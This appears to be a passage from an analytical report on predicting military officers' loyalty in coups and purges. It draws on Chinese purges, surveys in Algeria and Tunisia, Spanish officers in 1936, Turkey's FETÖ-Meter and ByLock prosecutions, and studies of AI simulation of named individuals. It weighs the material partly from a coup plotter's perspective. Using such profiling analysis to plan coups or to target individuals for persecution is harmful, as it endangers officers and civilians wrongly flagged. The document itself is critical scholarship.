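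For the same reason, a purge can't serve as ground truth about loyalty. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Beijing accused the two generals of disloyalty as well as corruption. But a general who took bribes might still have defended Xi against a coup, and nobody attempted one that would have tested this. In the Deccan Herald, Christopher Johnson, a former US intelligence officer, attributed the break with Zhang to a more specific cause, saying Zhang had objected when Xi wanted to promote the general running the investigations. If Johnson is right, the decisive event was a recent argument at the top of the party, which no list of postings would have included.

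### Surveys that reached soldiers through social media

Surveys avoid some of this guesswork because they ask soldiers for their opinions. The political scientist Sharan Grewal ran such a survey in Algeria, where mass protests began in 2019. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) uses answers from 2,235 people who said they were military personnel. Grewal recruited them through two Facebook advertisements between April 2019 and February 2020 (Grewal 2023, *Supplementary Materials for "Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria"*).

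The answers differed by rank in ways that a government might not have heard about from its generals. *Algeria's Uprising*, by Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec, reports that soldiers and junior officers gave very high support to the protest movement and to President Bouteflika's resignation, while senior officers were much more critical of democracy and popular revolution. A general planning to use force against the protesters would have had reason to worry about the loyalty of his lieutenants.

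In a passage quoted by ffm-online, Grewal reports that Tunisian officers from the neglected interior were almost twice as likely to side with protesters as officers from the coast. Many protests start in the interior, and he argues that soldiers are reluctant to repress their own group. Foreign training also seems to matter. Grewal's *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia* draws on interviews and two surveys of Tunisian personnel. Those who had trained in the United States were more willing than those who had trained in France to let serving personnel vote and to see retired officers become president or defence minister.

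These results don't show an individual officer's allegiance. If, for example, 25% of coastal officers and 50% of officers from the interior sympathised with the protesters, someone who treated every officer from the interior as a sympathiser would be wrong about half of them. The Algerian sample is also far from a random sample of the officer corps, because it consists of people who answered an advertisement and described themselves as military.

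The questions were about protests, and an officer who refuses to shoot demonstrators may also refuse to help overthrow a president. Grewal attributes the Algerian army's restraint partly to the protesters, who stayed nonviolent and fraternised with the soldiers. The same personnel, with the same opinions, might have behaved differently if the crowd had been violent.

### Spanish officers in July 1936

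Spain provides a rare chance to compare officers' careers with what they did in a coup. On 17 July 1936 part of the army rose against the Second Republic. The revolt succeeded in about half the country and began a civil war, so thousands of officers ended up on one side or the other. *Fighting Against Democracy* (La Parra-Pérez, 2014), a draft of a study he later published, covers 11,873 of them. It excludes chaplains, doctors, veterinarians and others who could not command armed forces.

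Military yearbooks provided each officer's branch, rank, seniority and progress up the promotion list. A catalogue by Carlos Engel, who had searched the official bulletins of both governments for promotions, trials, expulsions and executions, provided the side each man took. A probit regression, a method for cases with two possible outcomes, then estimated how the probability of rebelling changed with each of several characteristics while the others stayed the same.

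About 80% of the officers sided with the rebels, but the share was 93% in rebel-controlled territory and 65% in the Republic's. Even after accounting for the officers' careers, being in rebel territory raised the probability of rebelling by 21 percentage points. La Parra-Pérez attributes this to coercion. The rebels shot opponents from the first night, while officers in the Republic's territory had some time and freedom to choose. The government also released soldiers from obedience to rebel officers.

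Officers' careers mattered mainly where they had that freedom. In the draft, each rank an officer had gained since 1931 lowered his probability of rebelling by about 3 percentage points in the Republic's territory. Officers whose prospects had worsened when the government abolished the highest rank were 6 points more likely to rebel. Having a senior officer who rebelled raised the probability by about 14 points.

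The published version, *For a fistful of pesetas?* (La Parra‐Pérez, 2019), confirms that careers and superiors mattered but narrows the claim about promotions. *The Political Economy of the Army in a Nonconsolidated Democracy* (La Parra-Perez, 2019) finds that only recent career progress was clearly related to the side an officer took. Promotions before 1935 were not, and the evidence on officers who had lost out when the government revised earlier promotions was weak. Aviators, whose service the Republic had favoured, were almost 20 percentage points less likely to rebel than artillerymen. Officers were also less likely to rebel in areas where left-wing parties had done well in the February elections.

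The draft gives reason for caution about inferring an officer's faction from his postings. Historians often describe the *africanistas*, officers formed by the colonial wars in Morocco, as the heart of the rebellion. But years of service in the special African units did not make an officer more likely to rebel. In rebel territory, officers with more years in those units were even slightly less likely to do so. If an analyst in June 1936 had marked every veteran of those units as a likely rebel, the label would have added almost nothing to a forecast of who would rebel, even though everyone in Spanish politics recognised the category.

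Even an officer's whole file might have done little to help predict which side he would take. Someone with no files who guessed that every officer would rebel would have been right about 80% of the time, and a promotion that shifts the probability by 3 points rarely changes the best guess about one man. Two of the strongest influences, who controlled the area and which side the senior officer took, became known only once the coup had started. La Parra-Pérez was explaining choices already made, which is easier than forecasting them.

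La Parra-Pérez labeled officers as loyalists or rebels based partly on how Franco's side judged them, not only on which side they served. Some officers served the Republic throughout the war and then entered Franco's army without punishment. He classified them as rebels because they had apparently served the Republic only because of where they happened to be. He classified officers as loyalists if they had fought for the rebels but Franco's side distrusted them. These two groups total 536 officers, or 4.5% of the sample, and his results barely changed when he dropped them along with some other doubtful cases. A more serious problem for a plotter is that the data have only two categories, so officers who waited to see who was winning appear as loyalists or rebels depending on where they ended up.

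### Former commanders and the officers who followed them

In Spain, shared postings did help somewhat to predict officers' conduct. In *Why do People Follow Leaders?*, Calafate, Carvalho and Salgado (2025) examined whether about 5,000 officers followed generals they had served under before 1936. They compared men who had held the same post a few years apart, some under a future rebel leader and others under a commander who had since retired. Those who had served under the future rebel were 13 percentage points more likely to rebel, although he no longer had authority over them. The study also found that former commanders had as much influence as current ones.

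This is much better evidence than promotions that a shared posting can matter in a coup. But a shared posting helps predict only that two officers will choose the same side, not which side they will choose. General Miguel Cabanellas had a reputation as a republican, and the government trusted him with one of the country's eight military districts, but he joined the rebellion. So did José Cuesta Monereo, who had been Cabanellas's aide-de-camp in 1934 and was serving under a loyal general when the coup came. Before July, Cuesta's link to Cabanellas would have looked like a reason to trust him.

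Calafate and colleagues also tested why officers followed their old commanders. If the generals had indoctrinated their subordinates, officers who had served under supporters of the 1923 and 1932 coups should have been more likely to rebel, even if those generals had since died or retired. The effect was small and not statistically significant. The evidence instead suggested that officers used their former commanders' choices to judge whether the coup would succeed, and that they expected a victorious patron to promote them. On this account, much of the influence came from news that reached officers in July 1936. An officer's personnel file could show which commanders' news he would take seriously, but not what that news would be.

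The government had judged its generals fairly well. It moved several suspects away from key posts, and six of the eight district commanders stayed loyal. But when the prime minister telephoned the districts during the coup, he found that younger officers had virtually deposed several of the loyal commanders.

### What private messages could add

Communications reveal an officer's intentions more directly than other records do. Cuesta knew a great deal about the conspiracy, including that Cabanellas was part of it, which the government did not know. Nothing in either man's career revealed this, but an intercepted conversation between them might have. This is the best argument for a government to read its officers' messages when it is looking for an existing plot.

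The officers a plotter most needs to understand are usually those nobody has approached, and they may never have written about a coup. An analyst would have to work from indirect signs, such as political opinions, complaints about superiors, or how attached an officer seems to the army. A language model can search for these signs in far more text than a security office could read. Even if it identified every opinion correctly, someone would still have to work out how those opinions would affect the officer's conduct.

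An officer's loyalty to the government is hard to infer from his party politics or his attachment to the army. La Parra-Pérez quotes the historian Stanley Payne's judgement that General Emilio Mola, who organised the Spanish plot, had no interest in political parties, like most officers, and wanted the revolt to be essentially an army movement. An accurate analysis of Mola would therefore have found little party allegiance and a strong attachment to the army he led into revolt. An employee who feels detached from a company may simply leave, but some of the most dangerous officers are so attached to the army that they think it should govern.

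Officers also write messages with their readers in mind. The Brazilian officers who worked to keep Bolsonaro in office in 2022 wrote frankly to one another, but they were also encouraging their friends, passing on rumours and showing that they belonged. Although their messages are good evidence of what they themselves wanted, they don't reliably indicate what the officers they wrote about would have done. A proper test of whether messages predict officers' actions would need messages that many officers wrote before a coup and a reliable record of what each of them then did.

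Whom an officer contacts can be even more ambiguous than what the officer says. Two officers may message each other every day because they are plotting or because their children attend the same school. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkish authorities nevertheless treated use of one messaging app, ByLock, as evidence of allegiance.

### Preference falsification

These inferences are harder to make when officers have reason to lie. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", argues that people misrepresent their views when honesty would hurt them more than the discomfort of pretending. A disloyal officer risks his career, and perhaps his life, if his views become known, so he has the strongest motive to make his record look like everyone else's.

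In a 2014 speech to senior officers at Gutian, Xi Jinping discussed General Xu Caihou, a retired vice chairman of the Central Military Commission who was under investigation for taking huge bribes. According to a version of the speech reported in the Deccan Herald, Xi said that Xu "always solemnly professed undying loyalty and love toward the party" but had long ago abandoned it. Xi had an interest in making a disgraced general look like a hypocrite. Even so, Xu's professions of loyalty were worthless as evidence of his allegiance, because honest and corrupt generals alike would have made them in that army.

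Messages can become a worse guide to loyalty once officers know about surveillance. In a hypothetical group of 100 officers, 20 are disloyal. While they believe that nobody is reading their messages, 10 of the disloyal officers and 4 of the loyal ones complain about the leader in writing. An analyst would be right to suspect anyone who complains, since 10 of the 14 are disloyal. When the officers learn that someone is reading their messages, 9 of the disloyal complainers stop, while the loyal ones continue because they feel they have nothing to hide. Only 1 of the 5 remaining complainers is disloyal, the same share as among all 100 officers, so a complaint is no longer evidence of disloyalty. Real loyal officers might stop complaining too, but then the analyst would have fewer complaints to read.

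Officers aren't always so careful. Among the Brazilian conspirators, even a colonel from the army's intelligence centre discussed the plot by phone. Career records are also harder to falsify than opinions, because an officer can't easily invent a posting or hide a demotion. But the Spanish evidence suggests that such facts are only modestly related to conduct.

Xi had far more information about his officers than an outside analyst would. He said in 2016 that he personally vetted and spoke to candidates for promotion, and he had built a system that gave him intelligence from deep within the ranks. He still lost confidence in nearly all of the top generals he had chosen. One explanation is that he depended on other people to compile and interpret the record. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, points out that Miao Hua was primarily responsible for keeping political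 dossiers on senior officers and recommending officers for promotion, until Xi purged him too in November 2024. Saunders thinks earlier attempts at closer monitoring failed because the monitors became corrupt. A dossier can therefore mislead because the officer has reason to hide his views, and because the person writing it may have reason to protect or ruin him.

Researchers have ways of reducing the incentive to lie. Koehler, Grewal and Albrecht (2022) used an experiment to study the problem in Tunisia in *Who fakes support for the military?*. One standard technique, the list experiment, asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A randomly chosen half of them see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two halves' average answers estimates the share of people who agree with it. Respondents can safely be honest because the researcher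 never learns who holds the sensitive view. For the same reason, the technique can't tell a plotter whether a particular battalion commander is loyal.

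## Turkey's point system for judging officers after the 2016 coup attempt

Turkey's navy used records to score each of its officers and try to identify the disloyal ones. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the armed forces had tried to overthrow the government. Soldiers bombed parliament, blocked the Bosphorus bridges and took the chief of the general staff hostage. The attempt collapsed within hours, after about 250 people had died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric then living in Pennsylvania, and said they had spent years secretly placing members in the forces. It calls the movement the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ. The movement denies involvement.

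Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who headed the navy's personnel department, designed the scoring system, an Excel spreadsheet that added up points and became known as the FETÖ-Meter. He called it a "decision support program" for uncovering "crypto" Gülenists, meaning officers who hid their membership. Yaycı built it for a government that was purging its forces after a coup attempt, but plotters assessing an army beforehand would have to draw the same kind of inference from similar records, and no other scoring of officers' allegiance is as well documented. Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, printed the scoring card in a 2018 book, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. Turkut and Yıldız (2021) set out its main weights and interviewed officers who had lost their jobs in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, a study published by the civil liberties group Statewatch.

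### Data, criteria and score bands

Yaycı's unit opened on 11 September 2016 on the navy commander's orders. Yaycı said data were easy to get because institutions sent everything when the unit wrote to them. Sixteen ministries and 25 other public bodies supplied records, according to a state news agency report that Turkut and Yıldız cite. The unit received 19 million lines of banking data from the state deposit insurance fund and processed phone and internet records for about a million mobile numbers. It already had the navy's personnel files, so it had more data than most coup plotters could hope to get.

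The unit profiled about 810,000 people. *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), an article in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, describes them as serving and retired officers and their relatives.

The number of criteria kept growing. Şener's card had 58 main criteria and more than 200 sub-criteria, the state news agency later counted 70 and 249, and Yaycı himself spoke of 97 and about 290. Turkut and Yıldız sort them into four kinds:

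- private life, such as a divorce in 2015 or 2016
- career, such as grades, promotions and postings
- social circle, such as an account at Bank Asya, which businessmen from the movement had owned, or use of the messaging app ByLock
- relatives, whom the unit checked for many of the same connections.

An officer's total placed him in one of four bands. Even in the lowest band, below 1 point, his unit would monitor him. From 1 to just under 2 he faced a thorough investigation, and from 2 to just under 3 he was to be suspended or dismissed. At 3 or above, the rule was "shall be dismissed". Şener wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero, and that an officer who did still came under investigation as a suspect.

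### A successful officer's score

The card gives a range of points for most criteria. The table shows the ranges for an officer with a successful career and no connection to Gülen.

| Career item | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| High graduation grades | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Early promotion | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Post as aide or chief of staff to a senior commander | 0.10 | 0.40 |
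| Staff officer training at the Military Academy | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| NATO or military attaché posting | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **0.75** | **2.50** |

The navy would monitor this officer if he received the lowest weights and suspend or dismiss him if he received the highest. Teaching at a military school could have added up to 0.6 to his score, and a total of 3.1 would have put him in the top band. Turkut and Yıldız give no rule for choosing a figure within each range, so the outcome could depend on how suspicious the person filling in the card already was. They also list no criterion that lowers a score.

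The government had a reason for treating success as suspicious. According to Daily Sabah, the movement had used sham trials to jail officers who opposed it, making way for its own people, and had cheated in various public-sector exams. If so, an officer who rose quickly in those years was somewhat more likely than his colleagues to be a member, but good officers also rise quickly. The card makes this problem worse by counting the same success several times. Good grades and evaluations help an officer get into staff training, which helps him get the attaché's post, so six items that look like separate pieces of evidence may amount to little more than one.

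Some dismissals followed this pattern. One former officer told Turkut and Yıldız that the navy had justified his dismissal by citing a master's degree from Purdue University in the United States, a score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam, a posting as an attaché and work on sensitive projects. Adem Yavuz Arslan, an exiled journalist, applied the criteria to Yaycı and gave him 5.8 points, according to Güven, another journalist critical of the government. Arslan is not a neutral source, and nobody can check the figure without Yaycı's full file, but the worked example shows that a successful admiral could plausibly score high.

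### Scoring what had already happened

One criterion was an officer's conduct during the coup attempt. It was worth between 1.8 and 3 points, depending on whether the unit suspected him, strongly suspected him or believed that he had taken part directly. The full 3 points for direct participation were enough for dismissal, even if the rest of his file was blameless.

Checking whether known participants had high scores would not test the system, because the unit had given them points for participating. Statisticians call this problem leakage, meaning that the data used to make a prediction already contain the answer. To find out whether grades, bank accounts and relatives predicted anything, someone would have to remove the item on conduct, score everyone as of June 2016 and compare the results with what each officer did in July. Turkut and Yıldız do not describe such a test.

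Several other criteria would have been useless or nonexistent in June 2016. Officers received points for asking to retire or resign between July 2016 and March 2017, and for belonging to associations that the government closed by decree after the coup attempt. Before then, many of these associations were lawful and open to anyone.

An officer's relatives could add more points to his score than his entire career. A relative's dismissal under an emergency decree was worth up to 2.5 points, enough on its own to put an officer in the band for suspension or dismissal. Suppose two brothers serve in the navy and the government dismisses the elder by decree. The younger can lose his post as a result, and his dismissal may then count against a cousin, since the card covered distant relatives as well as close ones. If the first dismissal was a mistake, it can lead to more mistaken dismissals in the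 family, each of which looks like further evidence of a network. Pre-trial detention also added points, so an officer whose score led to his arrest would have a higher score afterwards.

There was no independent record of who belonged to the movement that could have exposed such errors. Membership was secret, and almost everyone accused denied it. Confessions are weak evidence because, according to a man who attended one of Yaycı's briefings, Yaycı offered officers a safe way out if they told what they knew. Some of the dismissed officers described torture during interrogations. Court convictions are not an independent check, since the courts often relied on the same kinds of evidence as the navy.

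Yaycı's staff also judged their own rivals. He chose the staff from his personal associates and from officers who had been defendants in Ergenekon and Balyoz, two mass trials of alleged coup plotters that the government now blames on Gülenists. These men had good reason to know who had helped the movement and to want revenge. A former member of the unit told Turkut and Yıldız that the system was built on lists the defendants in those trials had already drawn up, and that some of the officers listed were dead.

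Yaycı said that he began working on such a system seven or eight years before the coup attempt and that the authorities knew about it. If he was right, the state had some form of profiling for years and the coup attempt still took place. Turkut and Yıldız don't report how many of the participants were on the early lists, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether the method could predict anything.

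### How many officers lost their posts

The published totals look contradictory at first, mainly because they cover different periods and different parts of the forces.

| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | September 2018 | Suspects whom Yaycı's system had identified in the navy |
| 2,620 | December 2020 | Navy expulsions connected with the system |
| 3,934 | December 2020 | All navy expulsions |
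| 13,682 | July 2018 | Dismissals from all the armed forces under the emergency decrees |
| 20,566 | December 2020 | All expulsions from the armed forces |
| 21,650 | April 2021 | All dismissals from the armed forces, according to the defence minister |

The last three figures are consistent because the smallest covers only the two-year state of emergency, and the government kept dismissing officers afterward under a new law. The minister added in April 2021 that another 3,157 cases were in progress, so the final total is probably higher.

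The sources conflict on how many of these people lost their posts because of the FETÖ-Meter. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 military dismissals to it, "without exception". Güven links it to 2,620 of the navy's 3,934 expulsions, about two thirds, and says the government was only then introducing it in the land forces. Güven's figure is more credible because the minister's total of 20,311 starts in July 2016, two months before Yaycı's unit opened, and Turkut and Yıldız themselves mention that the land forces had a different system. Many of the other dismissals probably rested on similar reasoning but not on this spreadsheet.

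The system had identified 4,500 navy suspects by 2018, but only 2,620 expulsions were connected with it two years later, a gap that is harder to explain. Some suspects may have already retired, in which case the navy could only take away their ranks, as it did with 251 people. Others may have cooperated or cleared their names.

The military said that 8,651 soldiers, or 1.5% of its personnel, took part in the coup attempt. Even if all of them were among the 21,650 people dismissed, about 13,000 of those dismissed, or 60%, had not taken part. The real share is probably larger, because the 8,651 included 1,676 private soldiers and 1,224 cadets, many of whom may not appear in the dismissal figures. If none of them do, at least 15,900 of those dismissed, or 73%, had not taken part.

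This doesn't prove that the 13,000 weren't members. The government was looking for hidden members, and a member might have stayed at home on 15 July because nobody had told him about the plan. A cadet who had never heard anything from Gülen could have taken part because an officer ordered him to. The purge was based on suspected loyalty, while the count of participants records conduct, and the conduct of officers who stayed out of the coup attempt can't show whether the suspicion was right.

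### What using ByLock was taken to prove

The system gave officers 4 points for using ByLock, more than for directly participating in the coup attempt. ByLock was an encrypted messaging app available from early 2014 until early 2016. Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, got into its main server in Lithuania in early 2016 and concluded that the app existed only for Gülen's followers. The case is an unusually large test of what communications data can show about allegiance.

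Much of the detail comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). MİT found 215,092 registered accounts, but users had not given their names. To identify them, the authorities searched internet providers' logs for Turkish connections to the server's nine addresses and matched them to phone and broadband subscribers. A list from March 2017 contained 129,862 users.

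Some of the people on the list had never used the app. In December 2017 the authorities removed 11,480 people, about 9% of the March list, whose phones had connected to the ByLock server without their knowledge through a trap application called Purple Brain. Daily Sabah's *feto installed bylock on 11480 smartphones without user permission* (2017) has a misleading headline, because DW quotes the prosecutor's office as saying only that someone had redirected these users to ByLock's addresses, not that ByLock was installed on their phones. About 1,000 of the 11,480 were in custody, and the prosecutor said he would ask for their release if there was no other evidence against them.

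The prosecutor blamed the movement, which he said had wanted to hide its real users in a crowd of innocent ones. If he was right, the movement had foreseen that the state would treat a connection as evidence and had deliberately created false connections for the 11,480 people in advance. Experts working for the authorities later said they could tell such connections from genuine ones, but by then many people had been under suspicion for a year or more.

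Even if the list had been correct, an analyst would still have had to infer from a connection that the subscriber had used the app himself, that he used it because he belonged to the movement, that he knew of and shared its alleged violent aims, and that he would therefore have joined a coup.

There is decent evidence linking the ByLock app to the Gülen movement. Gülen's private secretary was an early user, and police analysts reported that 5,922 of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret structure in law enforcement had used the app. The man who held its licence told investigators in 2021 that he now thought a friend had developed it for the movement, but he hoped for a lighter sentence in return for information, so his statement is weak evidence by itself. Defence experts responded that anyone could download ByLock from the ordinary app stores, that other apps had most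 of the same features, and that many of the recovered messages were unrelated to the movement.

The evidence is much weaker as proof of intent. Turkey's Court of Cassation accepted that the movement had seven layers and that people in the lowest two did not necessarily know of any violent aims. Suspects' statements indicated that the app had spread to the lower levels too, so teachers and donors would be on the same list as the organisers of a coup.

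Judging by the navy's figures, ByLock accounted for only a minority of its suspects. Daily Sabah reports that investigators found 1,500 users among about a million phone numbers, which it says belonged to serving and former naval officers. A million is implausibly high for one navy's officers, so the list probably included the numbers of relatives or contacts. Even if all 1,500 users were officers, at least 3,000 of the 4,500 suspects must have come under suspicion for other reasons.

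By May 2016, MİT had also given the police and other institutions some of the ByLock data, the internet addresses of people who had connected to the server. This did not prevent the coup attempt on 15 July, and the government's warning came from an officer who reported the plot that afternoon. This is a slightly unfair test of the data, because MİT did not send prosecutors its first list of users until December. The app had also stopped working months before the coup attempt, so its messages would not have included the final preparations.

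### Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye and what followed

Yüksel Yalçınkaya was a schoolteacher in Kayseri. A Turkish court convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because it found that he had used the ByLock app, which he denied. The court also cited his account at Bank Asya and his membership of a trade union and an association.

On 26 September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated Yalçınkaya's right to a fair trial, his freedom of association and the principle that nobody may be punished without law. Under Turkish law, the offence required knowledge of the organisation's aims and an intention to further them. The judges found that the Turkish courts had inferred both almost automatically from the use of ByLock, without establishing either for Yalçınkaya himself. He also had no proper chance to challenge the data. The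 government had refused to give him the raw files, arguing that they covered more than a hundred thousand other people and were unreadable without special software.

The Court accepted that some ByLock users, and even many, had used the app for the movement's business, but it objected to drawing conclusions about every user from what some of them had written. A security service deciding whom to watch needs less proof than a criminal court, but it would make the same error if it assumed that everyone on the list had the same intentions.

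Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister called it unacceptable for the Court to re-examine evidence that Turkish courts had found sufficient. Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey*, a submission to the United Nations, reports that the court in Kayseri convicted Yalçınkaya again in September 2024.

The Grand Chamber had called the problem systemic, with about 8,500 similar applications pending, and smaller panels of the Court have since applied the ruling to large groups of applicants. They found violations for 239 applicants in July 2025 and another 2,420 that December. *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*, from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a monitoring group run by Turkish exiles, put the total at 3,554 after another round in June 2026. Kara (2026), in *AİHM’den 947 başvurucu için ihlâl kararı*, reported that three more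 judgments in late September covered 947 applicants. The government argued in those cases that the convictions also rested on union membership, bank records, phone records and social media posts. The Court considered this evidence but saw no reason to depart from Yalçınkaya.

In May 2026 the Grand Chamber extended the reasoning beyond ByLock in the case of Şaban Yasak, whom a Turkish court had convicted over his work in the movement's educational network. The judges held by 11 votes to six that this earlier, lawful work did not show that he knew of terrorist aims, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) by ECBA, an association of European defence lawyers.

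Turkey's Constitutional Court has not followed Strasbourg. In June 2026 it unanimously upheld the conviction of Derya Baş, who had received more than six years in prison. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court rejects rights violation claim in ByLock conviction* describes the evidence, which in her case included the content of messages that investigators attributed to her. The messages indicated that she had attended gatherings, collected donations and arranged newspaper subscriptions. If the messages were hers, they are good evidence that she was active in the movement, but even by reading them, investigators could not tell what she would have done in a coup.

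### The government's case and its critics

The best argument for the FETÖ-Meter is that simpler methods had failed. Officers whom the government considered Gülenists had passed the ordinary checks for years, and Daily Sabah says that Gülen had told his followers to disguise themselves. Questioning them about their loyalty would be pointless, but an analyst might do better by looking for traces that were hard to hide, such as a payment, a shared examiner or the same number of right answers in a military school exam. Almost all the officers accused over the coup attempt denied taking part, and the system helped investigators find links between men who claimed not to know each other. The newspaper credits it with exposing 600 civilians who secretly directed members in the forces, and adds that some of the officers it identified later cooperated and named others.

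The card scored some persuasive evidence, such as a donation to a charity linked to the movement, but it also scored good graduation grades, which are much weaker evidence of a connection. The belief that members disguised themselves also made it hard for an innocent officer to clear himself, because an ordinary life could be treated as evidence of a good disguise. According to one man who attended a briefing in Mersin, Yaycı said there that an officer who claimed to have met his wife on a bus must be lying to hide an arranged match within the movement.

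Turkut and Yıldız call the result guilt by association. They argue that the system treated everyday activities as signs of terrorism and that it had no legal basis, because a naval commander's order can't authorise anyone to collect the private data of hundreds of thousands of people. Statewatch repeated these criticisms in its later submission and added that the unit had never sought a warrant.

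Their evidence about individual cases is narrower. Between October 2020 and January 2021, they interviewed ten dismissed officers whom they found through personal contacts and other interviewees. All ten had served in the navy, were living in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers, and denied any link with Gülen. People in that position have strong reasons to deny a link whether or not one existed, and ten interviews can't provide an error rate for a system that covered 810,000 people. Some of the officers' other claims are easier to test. One said that the navy had asked MİT whether he and about 2,000 others used ByLock, and had filed a criminal complaint before MİT answered. He said MİT later reported finding no trace of the app on his phone. After the coup attempt, the navy had still trusted five of the ten enough to promote them or give them important posts.

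Yaycı, who has since resigned, still defends the approach. Kutlu's *Müstafi Tümamiral Cihat Yaycı’dan önemli uyarı* reports that on the tenth anniversary of the coup attempt, Yaycı called for a central agency to fight the movement. The agency would combine intelligence and police data with service records, exam marks, addresses, schools, postings and promotions. His unit had already drawn on 41 public bodies, and its main difficulty was that it could not reliably tell which suspects were members.

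## How accurately one officer's conduct could be predicted

Nobody knows how often Turkey's FETÖ-Meter was right about an officer. Even when researchers know the right answers, a test can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another.

### Why "90% accurate" means little

The sensitivity of a test for identifying officers who would join a coup is the share of those officers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other officers that it clears. Its precision is the share of flagged officers who would join.

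Suppose that 50 of an army's 1,000 officers would join, and that the test catches 80% of them and clears 90% of the rest.

| | Would join | Would not join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test classifies 895 of the 1,000 officers correctly, so its makers could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but only 40 of the 135 officers it flags would join, a precision of about 30%. An analyst who assumed that nobody would join would be correct for 95% of the officers but would identify none of the joiners.

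A plotter who approached all 135 would be talking to 95 officers who would not join. Even if each of them had only a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the plot would almost certainly be exposed. A government that dismissed all 135 would lose those 95 officers and still keep ten who would have joined.

Precision is low here mainly because the base rate, the share of all officers who would join, is low. The general formula is:

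Precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision is about 7% if 1% of officers would join, 67% if 20% would, and 89% if half would. Even when a test has far fewer false alarms, most of its flags can be wrong if the trait is rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a paper on detecting fake images and video, gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. If 1% of all items are fake, 48% of the items it flags are fake.

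*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with a detector of economic announcements in a price series. When every date on a list had an announcement, the detector produced no false detections. When only about one date in ten had one, 81.7% of its detections were false. A test that worked well on a group of known conspirators could likewise produce mostly false detections in an ordinary officer corps.

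Some tests give a probability that an officer will join a coup instead of a yes or no. They are well calibrated if about 30% of the officers given a 30% probability do join. Calibration matters to anyone deciding whether a 30% chance is worth a dangerous conversation. But checking calibration takes many predictions with known outcomes, and many armies go a generation without a coup attempt.

### Getting ten commanders right

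A plotter may care less about 1,000 officers than about the ten commanders whose units could decide the outcome. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35% (0.9^10). At 75% each, the chance is about 6%. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten right, the plotter would need to be about 99% accurate on each.

Errors in predicting different officers' conduct would probably be correlated. In July 1944, Hitler's survival upset the conspirators' expectations about many officers at once. If an AI model's estimate of the political mood were wrong, its predictions about several commanders could be wrong for the same reason.

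Suppose that the model reads the general situation correctly 80% of the time, and is then 95% accurate about each commander. The other 20% of the time, it misreads the situation and is only 70% accurate. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but the results for a group of ten change:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All ten predictions right | 35% | 48% |
| Four or more wrong | 1% | 7% |

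In the extreme case, where the model is either right about everyone or wrong about everyone, all ten predictions are right 90% of the time and all ten are wrong 10% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make both a perfect forecast and a disastrous one more likely. They also make agreement between the predictions less reassuring, because the same mistake could affect all ten. The calculation leaves out the possibility that each commander is waiting to see what the other nine do.

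### Simulating a named person

There appears to be no published test of how well AI can predict what named officers would do in a coup. The closest research asks language models to answer questions as a particular person would. For the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, completed surveys and played games for money. The researchers have since revised the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had to predict participants' answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes without having seen them.

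| Method | Share of survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People change their minds and answer carelessly, so the participants' own consistency is a useful benchmark for the simulations, which did well against it. Predictions based on demographic facts alone were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, so most of the improvement over that guess came from what people had said about themselves.

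The extra information didn't help predict choices that cost the participants money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share, the simulations built from interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The games are a closer comparison than the survey to an officer's decision about joining a coup, because the participants had something to lose, but the stakes were far lower.

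A tougher test produced weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the people's answers with their twins' answers in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. On a separate accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

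Several of the twins' weaknesses would matter for officers. Their answers tracked people's answers less well on political questions and on questions where some answers look better than others. They were also less accurate for people with strong political views than for moderates. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the person it was meant to imitate. If the twins of ten commanders all gave answers close to the same generic ones, their errors would be correlated.

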